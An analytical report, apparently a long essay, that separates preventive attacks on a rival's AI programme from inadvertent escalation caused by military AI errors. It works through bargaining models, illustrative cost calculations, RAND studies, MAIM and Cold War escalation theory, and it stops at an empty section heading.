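# Preventive War and Inadvertent Escalation as Separate Risks in Models of AI and Great-Power Conflict

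## Two ways AI could lead to a great-power war

Artificial intelligence could contribute to a war between great powers in two different ways. The first is preventive war, in which a government attacks a rival's AI programme before that programme shifts the balance of power. An AI programme here means the rival's whole effort to build the most capable AI, including its companies, data centres, chips and researchers. The second is inadvertent escalation, in which military AI contributes to an error that grows into a war nobody planned. Military AI here means the AI that armed forces use for intelligence, warning, targeting, planning or control of weapons. Scholars studied both dangers long before AI.

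Two invented cases show the difference. In the first, intelligence officers tell a president that a rival is months away from artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks. The rival is not preparing to attack anyone. The president's advisers argue that their country will never again be in as good a position to fight. After a week of meetings, she orders missile strikes on the rival's largest data centres.

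In the other case, two navies are shadowing each other during a dispute over an island. An AI system that combines radar, satellite and radio data falsely reports that one side is readying its missiles. A commander on the other side disperses his launchers in response. Analysts on the first side mistake this for preparation to strike, and within hours ships are firing, although neither government wanted a war.

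A better warning system would have helped the commander but made no difference to the president. A credible threat of retaliation might have stopped the president, but it would have made the commander act sooner, because he already believed that an attack was coming.

### Terms for starting a war and for widening one

The usual terms for the president's choice come from the study of first strikes. *Striking First* (2006), a monograph by the US research organisation RAND for the US Air Force, treats an attack as preemptive when the attacker believes that the enemy is about to strike and would rather strike first than be struck first. Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967 is the textbook example. An attack is preventive when the threat is further off and the attacker would rather fight now than later, usually because the military balance is shifting in the rival's favour. Israel's 1981 raid on Iraq's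 Osirak nuclear facility and the US-led invasion of Iraq in 2003 were both preventive. A preventive attacker need not be certain that the rival will attack one day, because the possibility may be enough. The underlying difficulty is what theorists call the commitment problem, which is that a state gaining power cannot credibly promise not to use it later.

The US National Security Strategy of 2002 used "preemption" for both preemptive and preventive attacks, and public debate has confused the two ever since. The difference matters legally because international law accepts a truly preemptive attack as self-defence but usually does not accept a preventive one. Urgency does not reliably distinguish them. In 1981, Israeli leaders faced a long-term threat but thought they had to strike at once or lose the chance. RAND regards such cases as ambiguous and doubts that the label always matters. It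 does matter for AI. A strike on a data centre days before a decisive training run ends would look just as urgent, but it would be preventive because the urgency would come from a forecast about technology, not from any sign of an incoming attack.

The terms for the crisis at sea come from a later RAND monograph, *Dangerous Thresholds* (2008), which defines escalation as a rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict past some line that at least one side thinks important. Escalation is deliberate when leaders see that a step could widen the conflict and take it anyway. It is inadvertent when they intend the step but misjudge how the other side will see it. In 1950, for example, UN forces drove north through Korea after Washington had considered and dismissed the possibility that China would step in, and China entered the war. Escalation is accidental when it begins with something no leader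 intended, such as a navigation error or a unit acting on its own. On 24 August 1940, for example, a small force of German bombers hit London by mistake. The Royal Air Force raided Berlin the following night, which contributed to Germany's decision to begin the Blitz.

From here on, this report uses "inadvertent escalation" to cover both accidents and misjudged steps. RAND separates them because misjudgement calls for clearer thresholds, while accidents call for better training and rules of engagement. Combining them loses that detail, but in both cases no leader chose to escalate, so threats meant to deter that choice cannot prevent the escalation. This distinguishes both from preventive attack.

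"Deliberate" and "preventive" are not synonyms either, as an example from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, makes clear. Its brief on AI in military decision-making sets out scenarios in which technical failures lead to accidental, inadvertent or deliberate escalation, and the data-combining system from the naval crisis could figure in each of them:

- An enemy interferes with the system, which then fails in a way that nobody foresaw and sets off a cascade of further failures. The escalation is accidental.
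- The navy has trained the system badly, or uses it for a question to which it is unsuited, such as what the enemy intends. Bad information reaches commanders, and their response crosses a line that they did not see. The escalation is inadvertent in RAND's narrower sense.
- The navy discovers that someone has compromised the system. Leaders no longer know which of their forces would work or survive, and if war seems imminent they may escalate on purpose.

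Leaders in that last position act deliberately, and their motive is closer to preemption. They are not trying to stop a rival from overtaking them years later.

### Sorting wars by the purpose of the first large use of force

Because the two sets of terms overlap, a model needs its own rule for sorting wars. One workable rule classifies a war by the purpose of the first large use of force. "Large" means open military force on a scale that could by itself amount to war, such as missile strikes on another state's territory, but not a cyberattack, a collision at sea or the killing of one engineer. If the purpose was to keep a rival from growing stronger, and the rival was not about to attack, the war belongs to the preventive path. If forces opened fire because of an accident, a false report or a misjudged move, it belongs to the inadvertent path. This rule is a convention, and its usefulness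 depends on how well it handles borderline cases.

**A preventive attack on a wrong estimate.** The war would still be preventive if the president's intelligence officers were mistaken and the rival was years from AGI. In 1914 German leaders believed that Russia's industrial growth would soon make it too strong to defeat. They overestimated that growth, as many others did, but the belief still helped to push them into war. RAND comments that perceptions drive such decisions and that, until the fighting starts, facts matter only so far as they shape perceptions. With AI, errors of this kind would be common. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and that assessments of its capabilities are imprecise and often inaccurate. If a wrong estimate were enough to make a war inadvertent,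 almost no wars over AI would count as preventive.

The war would still count as deliberate escalation if the president wrongly hoped that the rival would absorb the strikes without retaliating. Deliberate escalation requires only that leaders recognise that a step could be escalatory, and RAND lists attacks on the homeland among the most obviously escalatory acts.

**A preemptive attack after a false alarm.** Suppose a false report convinces a whole government that missiles are about to be launched, and its leaders choose to fire first. Their attack would not count as preemptive under the US Defense Department's definition of the time, which requires incontrovertible evidence that an enemy attack is imminent. It would count under RAND's looser definition, because the attacker acts on belief. The sorting rule classifies this war as inadvertent because the leaders thought that war had already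 come and decided only who would shoot first. RAND's 2008 monograph takes a similar view when it compares a deliberate response to a false report of attack with accidental escalation.

A correct estimate would have stopped the president too, but the two errors count differently because each government misjudged something different. According to RAND, a state weighing preemption faces forces that already exist and struggles to read the enemy's immediate intentions, while a state weighing preventive war has to forecast capabilities that do not yet exist. Errors about intentions come from warning systems and crisis intelligence, and errors about capabilities come from long-range judgements about AI progress. Evidence on how often warning systems fail is therefore almost no help in estimating how often analysts misjudge a training programme.

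If the warning is true, the rule must be amended to classify the war by the rival's plan to attack. A state that learns that a rival is about to bomb its data centres may strike first, but the war still belongs to the preventive path because the rival's plan set it off.

Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, and Rendall and colleagues argue that an AI race would make a crisis there more likely to turn into war. Such a war could fall under either path or neither, depending on its cause. An attack on Taiwan's chip plants to stop a rival from pulling ahead in AI would be preventive. A war that began because one side misread a radar track would be inadvertent. If China invaded to take the island for reasons that long predate the AI race, the war would belong to neither path, even if AI competition had already worsened relations.

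Some writers doubt that the middle possibility deserves much attention. Pottinger and Turpin (2024), writing about Taiwan, argue that a military mishap might be a pretext for war but not its cause. Lin-Greenberg (2024), in *Wars are not accidents*, argues that few wars have begun without policymakers' authorisation and that leaders often hold back, as when US officials did not retaliate after Soviet troops shot down an American spy plane during the Cuban missile crisis. Both points should lower any estimate of how often an incident leads to war, but they are weaker reasons to reject the category itself. A government that attacks because of a false report has still authorised the attack, so the war may not count as inadvertent by Lin-Greenberg's test, though it does by the sorting rule. Part of the disagreement over whether such wars happen is therefore about how to define them.

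In principle, the rule still works when a government uses a collision as a pretext, because a government that had already decided on war had a purpose of its own. Identifying that purpose is harder. Historians long assumed that China entered the Korean War because UN forces advanced towards the Yalu river, on the Chinese border. Later work on Chinese records suggested that the trigger was the UN crossing of the 38th parallel, much further south.

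The Taiwan case also shows that the two paths do not account for the whole risk. Brookings' *Artificial intelligence, international security, and the risk of war* describes wars that begin because an aggressor trusts a new technology to bring quick victory. It warns that AI could inspire the same confidence, for instance by seeming to offer a way to kill or cut off the enemy's leadership at the outset. AI would contribute to such a war, but neither fear of a rising rival nor a false alarm would start it. RAND likewise excludes opportunistic aggression from its study because the attacker's aim is offensive from the beginning.

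**Sabotage that grows into war.** A government might plant malicious code in a rival's data centre to ruin a training run. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is a proposal that states deter a rival's bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage its AI projects. The saboteurs would expect to stay below the threshold of war, and they may well be right. In 1990 an assassin killed Gerald Bull, who was developing a "supergun" for Iraq that could have hit Israel. RAND cites the killing as an example of an anticipatory attack that did not trigger sustained conflict, and notes that wider fighting is less likely when the attacker's identity is unclear.

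This time the rival finds the code but cannot tell how far the intrusion reaches. The same intruder may be inside the rival's warning network, the system compromised in CSET's scenario, so the rival puts its forces on alert. The saboteur's government misunderstands the reason for the alert, and one side fires. The crisis may then escalate without any further trigger. HCSS, a Dutch institute for strategic studies, observes that escalation easily reinforces itself however it starts, because not losing becomes a goal in its own right.

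This war is a mixed case and needs its own class, because it required both a preventive motive for the sabotage and a misreading that led to war. Strictly applied, the rule classifies it as inadvertent, since the first large use of force came from the misreading, but that label leaves out why there was a crisis. The preventive label doesn't fit either, because the leaders who ordered the sabotage chose it to avoid open war. The probability of such a war is the chance of sabotage multiplied by the chance that sabotage leads to war, and a forecaster who enters it under both paths counts it twice.

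The class has to stay narrow, because nearly every war involves some fear of the future and some misjudgement. RAND warns that its mechanisms are ideal types and that a crisis often passes through more than one before becoming a war. A war belongs in the class only if it would not have happened without both the fear and the misjudgement.

### What a conflict model has to estimate

A conflict model is a simplified account, in words or equations, of how a war comes about. People use such models to forecast, but the models are more useful for showing how the chance of war would change if, for example, a government hid its data centres or kept AI out of its warning system.

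Rendall and colleagues treat automated warfare, misjudged power and preventive attack as parts of one risk of war. This suits their argument against a race to AGI, since they think a race makes all three worse. But a defence ministry has to choose between particular measures, and RAND points out that these can conflict. Steps to deter a deliberate attack may make accidents more likely. Confidence-building measures, such as hotlines or advance notice, are agreed practices that prevent misunderstanding between rivals, but they may also signal a reluctance to fight and so tempt the other side into aggression. A model with a single number for the risk of war cannot show one of these risks falling while the other rises.

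Estimating the two risks separately requires separate evidence for each. Analysts usually start with a base rate, the number of times an event has happened divided by the number of occasions or years in which it could have happened. Two wars in a hundred years give a base rate of 2 per cent a year. The hard part is choosing the reference class, the set of past cases used to calculate the rate. For an attack on an AI programme, the class might be every great power that watched a rival catch up, or only those states that considered bombing a rival's nuclear facilities, and these classes could give very different rates. For inadvertent war, the rate might be calculated per year or per crisis. Because there have been so few such wars, analysts also look at near misses, in which an error moved forces towards using violence but someone caught it in time.

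A base rate is an average over past years. A hazard is the chance per year that an event occurs, given that it has not occurred yet, and it can change from year to year. Very different hazards can produce almost the same total risk. For example, a hypothetical hazard of 1 per cent in each of ten years gives about a 9.6 per cent chance of war over the decade, while one of 5 per cent in each of two years and zero in the other eight gives about 9.8 per cent. We can only guess which pattern each path to war follows, but the preventive path may well resemble the short, high hazard, with the danger concentrated in the period when a rival is close to a breakthrough but has not yet reached it. The inadvertent path seems more like the long, low one, since every crisis in which forces rely on military AI is another chance for error.

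Any improvement on such guesses would have to come from theory, the historical record, simulations, incidents with deployed systems and expert forecasts, which differ a great deal in what they can establish. This evidence may support estimating the two paths separately, or it may be so thin that a single combined estimate would be just as informative.

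## Theory of a chosen attack on a rival's AI programme

War destroys things that both sides want, so two governments close to war could nearly always find a settlement that both would prefer. A theory of preventive attack has to explain why they fail to agree on one. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, argued that there are essentially two explanations if leaders are rational. Either the two sides conceal what they know about their own strength and resolve, or one side would have good reason to break a settlement later. Most arguments about attacks on AI programmes depend on the second explanation, known as the commitment problem.

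### The commitment problem step by step

In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) analyses a model in which two states divide a benefit worth 1 in every period. If they fight, the war permanently destroys part of the benefit and the winner takes all the rest from then on. Suppose, for illustration, that war would destroy 20 per cent of the benefit and that the rising state has a 30 per cent chance of winning today.

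1. Fighting today would give the rising state 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 per period on average, and the declining state 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. Together that makes 0.8, so peace saves 0.2, and any deal that gives the declining state between 0.56 and 0.76 is at least as good as war for both.
2. In the next period the rising state's chance of winning jumps to 70 per cent and stays there. It could now get 0.56 by fighting, so it will not settle for less, and the declining state can hope for 0.44 at most.
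3. The declining state sees this coming. The rising state would gladly promise it 0.56 for ever, but would have no reason to keep the promise once it was stronger, and no court could make it do so. Even the whole benefit today would not make up for the poorer periods to come, provided the declining state cares enough about the future.
4. The declining state attacks now, because 0.56 is better than 0.44.

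A sufficiently patient declining state attacks when Δ(1 − d) > d, where Δ is the rise in the rising state's chance of winning and d is the share that war destroys. In the example, 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32, which is more than 0.2, so the declining state attacks. If the chance of winning had risen only to 50 per cent, the left side would have been 0.16 and the declining state would have waited.

Powell's general condition is that war results when the shift in power from one period to the next exceeds the bargaining surplus, which is what is left after each side gets as much as it could by fighting. The shift therefore has to be both fast and large relative to the cost of fighting. If the same rise from 30 to 70 per cent took four equal steps, the condition would never hold, because after each step the declining state would still be strong enough to insist on acceptable terms at the next. An AI programme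 that could overturn the balance of power within months would give a rival far more reason to attack than one whose advances took a decade to reach factories and armies.

In Fearon's account, the declining state fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, even if it expects no attack. He gives the example of the war over Kuwait in 1991. Even if Iraq had gone on to conquer Saudi Arabia, it would not have invaded the United States, but it would have had great bargaining power over a country that relied on oil. Both governments in the model agree about who is stronger and understand each other's aims perfectly, so better intelligence would not prevent the war. This absence of misjudgment is the clearest theoretical difference from inadvertent escalation.

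Fearon argues, however, that a rising state may hand over some of the sources of its new strength to avoid being attacked, if it can do so reliably. In classical European diplomacy, states that gained territory sometimes let others make compensating gains. A state could in principle share chips or a trained model for the same reason, although the recipient would have to trust that it was getting the state's best model.

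If war would destroy half or more of what is at stake, no shift is large enough to satisfy the condition, because a chance of winning cannot rise by more than 100 percentage points. In this model, two governments certain of that much destruction would never fight a preventive war. A preventive attack on a nuclear power makes sense only to leaders who expect the fighting to stay limited, or at least see a good chance of it.

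Powell shows that the same mechanism can produce preemptive attacks. In these cases, power shifts because a state that keeps talking gives its enemy the chance to strike first. The mathematics alone therefore does not distinguish a planned strike on a data centre from a panicked launch in a crisis. The difference is the source of the shift, which is long-run growth for the planned strike and the advantage of shooting first for the panicked launch.

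It is less clear how well the model fits a strike on data centres. In Powell's simple version, war settles the matter permanently because one side eliminates the other, but a rival could rebuild destroyed data centres. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007), in *The Armed Peace*, object that the standard account does not specify how fighting solves the commitment problem. This objection is especially serious for AI, since a rival that rebuilt within two years would be rising again and would also have a grievance. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, add that large and rapid economic shifts are very rare. Ordinary growth will seldom meet Powell's condition, so the theory predicts preventive war over AI only if AGI turns out to be an exception, or if leaders think it will.

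Powell also describes a motive for war that does not require a sudden shift in power. A state may attack because maintaining its defences indefinitely would cost more than trying to eliminate the threat. An AI race could create that motive if both sides had to spend enormous sums to stay level, even if neither pulled ahead.

### A worked decision to attack

Powell's simple model does not include the chance that a strike fails to stop the programme, or treat nuclear retaliation as a risk separate from the ordinary costs of war. A rough comparison of expected costs can include both. On this view, a government attacks if:

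chance the rival gains dominance × loss if it does × chance the strike stops it > direct cost + chance of nuclear retaliation × cost of retaliation

The numbers in the table are illustrative, and the units are arbitrary.

| Input | Cautious government | Alarmed government | What anyone could observe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance the rival gains dominance | 0.3 | 0.9 | Leaders' statements and intelligence estimates, but not the true chance |
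| Loss if it does | 100 | 100 | Only indirectly, from what leaders say and what they have risked before |
| Chance the strike stops it | 0.4 | 0.8 | Number, location and protection of data centres; much less about hidden copies of software |
| Direct cost | 2 | 2 | Forces needed and likely military losses |
| Chance of nuclear retaliation | 0.05 | 0.05 | Doctrine, forces and exercises, but not the decision itself |
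| Cost of retaliation | 500 | 500 | Likely physical damage, but not how leaders would weigh it |
| Expected benefit of attacking | 12 | 72 | |
| Expected cost of attacking | 27 | 27 | |

The alarmed government attacks and the cautious one does not, although both face the same costs. They differ only in their beliefs, which may be false, about the rival's prospects and their own ability to stop the rival.

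Fairly small changes in its estimates would lead the cautious government to attack. It would do so if it put the chance of dominance at 0.7, which raises the expected benefit to 28, or if it put the chance of nuclear retaliation below 2 per cent. It would also attack if it considered the rival's dominance as bad as nuclear retaliation, since a loss of 500 raises the benefit to 60. That ranking is not absurd. The Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" implied something close to it, as Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who proposed MAIM, recall in a passage quoted by Rendall and colleagues. The alarmed government would hold back only if it put the chance of retaliation above 14 per cent.

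The comparison is crude. Its right side should count only the nuclear risk that the attack adds, because a rival's bid for dominance might lead to nuclear war anyway. It also counts a temporary setback as a failure, though a year's delay could be enough for a government that is a year behind. Finally, it assumes that the state has one set of interests, whereas Powell shows that a faction in power may choose a war that is bad for the country if victory would help it stay in office.

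### The RAND framework

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND study, Burdette and Demelash (2025) assess these pressures, assuming that rapid progress towards AGI continues. RAND published the final version as *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. The final version names four variables, in passages quoted by Clark (2025) in the AI research newsletter *Import AI 430*.

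The first factor is the expected shift in the balance of power. According to Burdette and Demelash, the odds of attack are higher if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages, and highest if they also expect rapid change and a lasting advantage for whoever develops it first. Powell's conditions are the size and speed of the shift. Durability also matters because a state that expected to catch up in six months would fear only six months of bad terms. If AI spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, the pressure to attack falls because lagging states have time to respond.

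The next factor is the effectiveness of the available preventive strategies, which corresponds to the chance that a strike stops the programme. If AGI requires enormous concentrations of computing power, a few data centres may be critical, and destroying them might stop the programme. Burdette and Demelash therefore recommend dispersed, hardened and redundant data centres.

The drawbacks of those strategies are a separate variable, and the largest potential one is escalation. A state might gamble on force, they write, if its leaders believed that AGI would leave them at the mercy of enemies committed to their destruction and that they could prevent this without setting off a general war. Leaders would have to hold both beliefs at once, and hope of a limited war is essential in Powell's model too.

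The last variable is whether leaders see conflict with the rival as inevitable. Conflict here includes excessive demands the rival might make once stronger, which is the bad peace that Fearon describes. In the worked decision, this belief affects the size of the loss, because a government that expected a stronger rival to leave it alone would have little to prevent, however large the shift in power.

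After applying the framework to three scenarios, Burdette and Demelash conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. They also find that a leading state is relatively more likely to attack to preserve its monopoly on AGI than a lagging state is to attack to prevent a rival from gaining one. The worked decision suggests that this is because a state that already had AGI would know what the technology could do, and might have gained military advantages that made a strike more effective and reduced its own losses. A state without AGI would have to act on a forecast, against a rival that was about to become stronger.

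RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* notes that uncertainty about what AGI will be like might make the pressure to attack preventively especially strong, but might also discourage leaders from taking great risks when they cannot tell how large or near the danger is. In the worked decision, uncertainty moves a government's estimate of the chance of dominance away from 0 or 1. That would restrain an alarmed government and might provoke one that had dismissed the threat.

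### MAIM and the incentive to sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang are more pessimistic, and think the incentive to sabotage a rival's bid for dominance is already part of relations between the AI powers. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* restates their argument as a chain of separate claims. The first is that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than AGI. The second is that China will therefore act to prevent this, through cyberattacks on data centres or even strikes on computing and energy infrastructure. Separating the claims is useful because doubts accumulate. Someone who gives the first claim a 50% chance, and the second a 50% chance if the first is true, should give both together only a 25% chance.

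The worked decision supports part of this argument. Suppose a cyberattack has only a 0.2 chance of stopping the programme, costs 1 and carries a 0.5 per cent chance of nuclear retaliation. For the cautious government, the expected benefit is 0.3 × 100 × 0.2 = 6 and the expected cost is 1 + 0.005 × 500 = 3.5. That government would therefore carry out the cyberattack, even though it would not launch a missile strike. MAIM is a much stronger argument about sabotage than about open preventive war, and a war that did result from sabotage would usually be a mixed case.

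MAIM's proponents hope that the threat of sabotage will be enough to deter rivals. Fearon's 1995 article makes a similar point, that a declining state would not need to attack now if it could commit to fighting later rather than giving in. Likewise, a state that could reliably sabotage a late-stage project would have less reason to bomb an early one. Critics think such threats are dangerous, and *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint instead.

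*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* draws a similarly worrying conclusion directly from Fearon's 1995 article. It argues that private information and especially commitment problems create a significant risk of war in the period before one state develops superintelligence. It calls such a war pre-emptive, though the mechanism it describes is mostly preventive.

### Objections and replies

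Rendall and colleagues take the danger of preventive war seriously, but concede that policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. Some evidence suggests that governments do not yet act as if AGI would decide everything. Washington has allowed Nvidia to ship its H200 chips to China under certain conditions, and Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing to superintelligence at all. But in 2024 a US congressional commission recommended a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI, and President Trump has proclaimed "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

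They reply that an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors, might end this disbelief. If leaders saw one happening in a rival's laboratories, an attack would become much more likely. This seems right to me only as a claim about timing.

 Disbelief lowers the hazard now, but it offers little protection in the months when the hazard would be highest.

**A strike would not stop the programme.** Rendall and colleagues also acknowledge that cyberattacks may fail. A programme spread over many sites, with copies of its software elsewhere, would be hard to destroy, and better algorithms may eventually let developers build superintelligence on widely available hardware. Espionage might also make any lead short-lived, which would reduce the need for an attack. The reply is that none of this is guaranteed. While the most advanced training still depends on a few very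 large sites, a strike could delay the programme, and a delay may be all that a close competitor wants. The objection is therefore strongest when the attacker is far behind and would have to keep striking for years.

One objection is that nuclear powers do not attack each other over computer research. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States, both nuclear-armed, going to war over activity that looks harmless. In reply, they cite the Cuban missile crisis, in which the United States risked nuclear war rather than let a rival gain a decisive strategic advantage. The crisis shows that leaders will run such risks, but it is weaker evidence that they would bomb a data centre, because the missiles in Cuba were unmistakably weapons and President Kennedy still chose a naval blockade over air strikes.

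**Fearon argues that AGI would not overturn nuclear deterrence.** His essay, "One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution", appears in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*. He argues that AGI would provide neither a reliable "splendid first strike", one that destroys an enemy's ability to retaliate, nor a perfect defence. Both tasks are extremely complex, and nobody could test a solution under real conditions. The defender could also use decoys, move forces at random, disconnect critical systems from outside networks or find other ways to deliver its weapons. Even a state with huge economic and conventional advantages from AGI could not safely invade a nuclear-armed peer. Fearon worries more that AGI would help individuals and small groups build weapons of mass destruction and undermine social cohesion.

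If he is right, the attacker still faces a serious risk of retaliation, and the rival's dominance is less frightening because it can't end in conquest. In the worked example, reducing the loss from 100 to 30 would cut even the alarmed government's expected benefit to 21.6, below the cost of 27, so it would hold back.

Karl Mueller replies in the same collection that stability depends on what decision-makers believe. A disarming first strike may be technically infeasible, but fear that a rival will soon be capable of one could still provoke an attack. Miles Brundage likewise warns that a state with this fear may feel compelled to strike first. Rendall and colleagues suggest that people speculating about superintelligence may be like gorillas wondering how humans could defeat them. That comparison is a reason to be less confident in Fearon's conclusion, but not to think the opposite conclusion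 more likely.

Fearon's 1995 article supplies another reply. A secure nuclear arsenal protects a state from invasion, but not from losing markets, allies and influence to a far richer rival, and a declining state may fight to avoid such a peace. Still, these losses are less serious than conquest, and leaders would have to risk nuclear war to avoid them. Fearon's 2025 essay is therefore a strong argument against preventive war between governments that believe it, but a much weaker one where leaders doubt that their arsenals will survive.

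### Evidence that could settle the disagreement

Much of the dispute depends on what leaders believe about AGI. Public speeches are poor evidence of this, because a politician may talk of winning a race merely to attract investment. Intelligence estimates, internal deliberations and costly choices, such as giving up chip sales, would reveal more. Exercises can also provide evidence. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that participants who thought AGI would give a first-mover advantage favoured a more aggressive government response, which would have meant bypassing normal procedures. An aggressive response need not be an attack, but the theory predicts this link between belief and action. Clark points out that explaining to leaders how powerful AGI could be might itself raise the risk of an attack.

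Analysts also need to know how visible a rival's progress would be, but theorists disagree about the effects of visibility. Sarah Kreps argues that the main danger is a long, ambiguous period before AGI, when states know little about each other's capabilities and intentions. A faster and more transparent race might therefore be safer. Powell's condition implies the opposite about speed, since a faster shift in power is harder to settle by bargaining. Each could be right about a different cause of war. Transparency helps when governments would otherwise miscalculate, but it does not ease a commitment problem, and it may confirm that the feared shift is coming. Powell observes that Britain became readier to fight in 1939 as it grew more certain of what Hitler wanted.

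The vulnerability of AI programmes is easier to study. Investigators can count large data centres, trace their power supplies and estimate how long replacements would take. They would also need to know whether copies of the most advanced models exist elsewhere, and whether an attacker could tell afterwards that it had destroyed what mattered. How long an attack would delay a programme is hardest to estimate in advance, and past attacks on nuclear programmes are probably the closest comparison.

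## Theory of escalation that nobody intended

In Powell's model, two governments can understand each other perfectly and still go to war. In theories of inadvertent escalation, neither government wants a war, but one of them misreads the other, or thinks that the other has misread it. The commander in the naval crisis dispersed his launchers because he was afraid of losing his missiles in the next few hours, not because he was trying to hold back a rising rival.

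### Reciprocal fear of surprise attack

The economist Thomas Schelling gave the classic account of this fear in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958). He asked whether two rational players could become victims of their expectations about each other. Each side fears an attack, and also fears what the other's fear may lead it to do. A small initial chance of attack could therefore grow through what he called a "multiplier" effect.

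Suppose that two governments each see a 10 per cent chance that the other will attack for reasons of its own, and that each percentage point of this fear makes a government half a point more likely to strike first. Even if neither side moves any missiles, each must then add 5 points to its estimate because the other is afraid, another 2.5 because its own fear frightens the other further, and so on. The total approaches 20 per cent. If each point of fear added 0.8 of a point instead, the total would approach 50 per cent.

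The greater the advantage of striking first, the less fear it takes to cause an attack. Suppose a government would lose nothing in peace, 60 in a war it starts, and 100 in a war the enemy starts. Striking is the better choice only if the government thinks the chance of an enemy attack is above 60 per cent. If its forces could survive a surprise attack, so that it would lose only 65 in a war the enemy starts, that threshold would rise to about 92 per cent. If instead its own first strike could disarm the enemy and reduce its loss to 20, the threshold would fall to 20 per cent.

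Schelling (1960), in *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, applied this reasoning to false alarms and other supposed triggers of accidental war. He argued that such triggers are dangerous only when both sides see an enormous advantage in starting the war, because otherwise a government can wait for better evidence. The same advantage explains why a threat would have hurried the naval commander instead of deterring him.

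Schelling also distinguished forces prone to accidents from forces prone to accidental war. Constantly keeping armed bombers in the air might cause more accidents. But those bombers are out of reach of a surprise attack, so their government can take its time over an ambiguous radar signal, and an enemy who knows this can be calmer too. A government that relies on launching within 15 minutes of a warning must risk either starting a war over a false alarm or losing its forces to a real attack. The leader who receives the warning can still stop the escalation by waiting, and is far more likely to wait if that doesn't mean giving up the ability to retaliate.

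### How conventional fighting can threaten nuclear weapons

The political scientist Barry Posen warned in *Inadvertent Nuclear War?* (1982) that once a conventional war has begun, pressures could push leaders towards decisions they neither intend nor wish to make. He developed the argument in a book, *Inadvertent Escalation* (1992), from a study of the military competition between East and West in Europe during the 1980s. In his account, ordinary operations on land, at sea and in the air can by themselves create pressure for nuclear escalation, without a freak accident or a leader who prefers it.

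Johnson (2021), in *Inadvertent escalation in the age of intelligence machines*, considers how AI affects each of Posen's three causes of such escalation. The first is the security dilemma, in which steps a state takes to protect itself make other states less safe. For example, a navy may destroy coastal air defences only to protect its own pilots, but those defences may also have been protecting nuclear missiles. The second is the fog of war, the confusion that makes it hard for leaders to know what is happening or control their own campaign. The third is offensive doctrine. Armed forces often favour plans to attack the enemy's forces and headquarters early, even when political leaders would prefer restraint.

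A war between the United States and China could combine all three:

1. American forces attack Chinese command centres to stop conventional missiles from hitting American ships.
2. Some of those centres also control nuclear missiles, so Chinese leaders lose contact with part of their nuclear force.
3. They cannot tell whether the loss was a side effect or the start of an attempt to disarm them.
4. They consider using nuclear weapons while they still can.

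The US Defense Department's 2019 report on Chinese military power acknowledged for the first time that attacks on the command centres for China's conventional missiles could inadvertently create nuclear "use-or-lose pressures", according to Defense News' *Why the Pentagon must think harder about inadvertent escalation*. An American president could prevent this by leaving those centres off the target list. Once they had been attacked, stopping the escalation would depend on a Chinese leader waiting to find out how much of the nuclear force was still intact.

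Johnson argues that AI makes this sequence more likely by improving conventional weapons and the sensors that guide them. An enemy that can track mobile launchers and submarines might destroy them with conventional weapons alone. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, doubts that this will work soon. A mobile launcher would probably have moved by the time a strike arrived, an attacker would have to find many launchers at once, and underwater drones have limited power and poor communications. Johnson replies that whether such an attack would succeed matters less than whether the other side thinks it would. He notes that Chinese analysts tend to overestimate American military AI, and compares this to Soviet worries about a missile gap. Horowitz's argument would therefore reduce the danger only if it convinced Chinese and Russian planners.

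### Less time and less reliable information

Military AI could also shorten the time leaders have to interpret a warning. The AI Frontiers commentary *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) says that leaders have traditionally had roughly 15 to 30 minutes to check a reported attack and choose a response. It argues that hypersonic glide weapons, which use AI-enabled guidance to manoeuvre around sensors and defences, cut this to less than ten minutes. Leaders lose this time because defenders detect the weapon late, and it is hard to say how much of the loss is due to AI. The loss also matters less to a government whose missile submarines would survive the strike.

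A more general worry is that AI will speed up conventional war. Horowitz suggests that governments afraid of losing within hours might adopt launch on warning (firing before enemy missiles land) or authorise local commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons. Haste also leads to worse decisions. AI Frontiers points out that in the Cuban missile crisis, US officials proposed many of their most dangerous options in the first days and later dropped them. A leader with only minutes to decide could still refuse to act, but it is safer to prevent this kind of escalation in peacetime, when a government decides whether its forces must fire before the enemy's weapons land.

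False information can use up whatever time remains. Horowitz explains that developers would have to train a warning system on simulated nuclear missile attacks because there are no records of real ones. The system might then misread something that the simulations left out. An enemy could also feed it false signals or poison its training data with corrupted examples. Johnson adds that a third party might attack a state's nuclear command network while posing as that state's rival. The victim could mistake this for the start of a first strike, and the two states could start fighting over an attack that neither had carried out.

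Johnson cites the 2019 crisis between India and Pakistan as a warning of what disinformation can do. After a terrorist attack in Kashmir, doctored images spread on social media and added to calls for retaliation. But the attack and the hostility were real, so it's difficult to tell how much the images contributed. Johnson acknowledges that nobody has tested how such techniques would work in a nuclear crisis.

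An analyst can stop a false report by checking it against a source that the same intruder could not have reached, such as a different type of sensor on a separate network. This is much easier before the report reaches a frightened leader. In the naval crisis, an analyst who saw only the system's combined assessment would not have known which source was wrong.

### Trust in machine output

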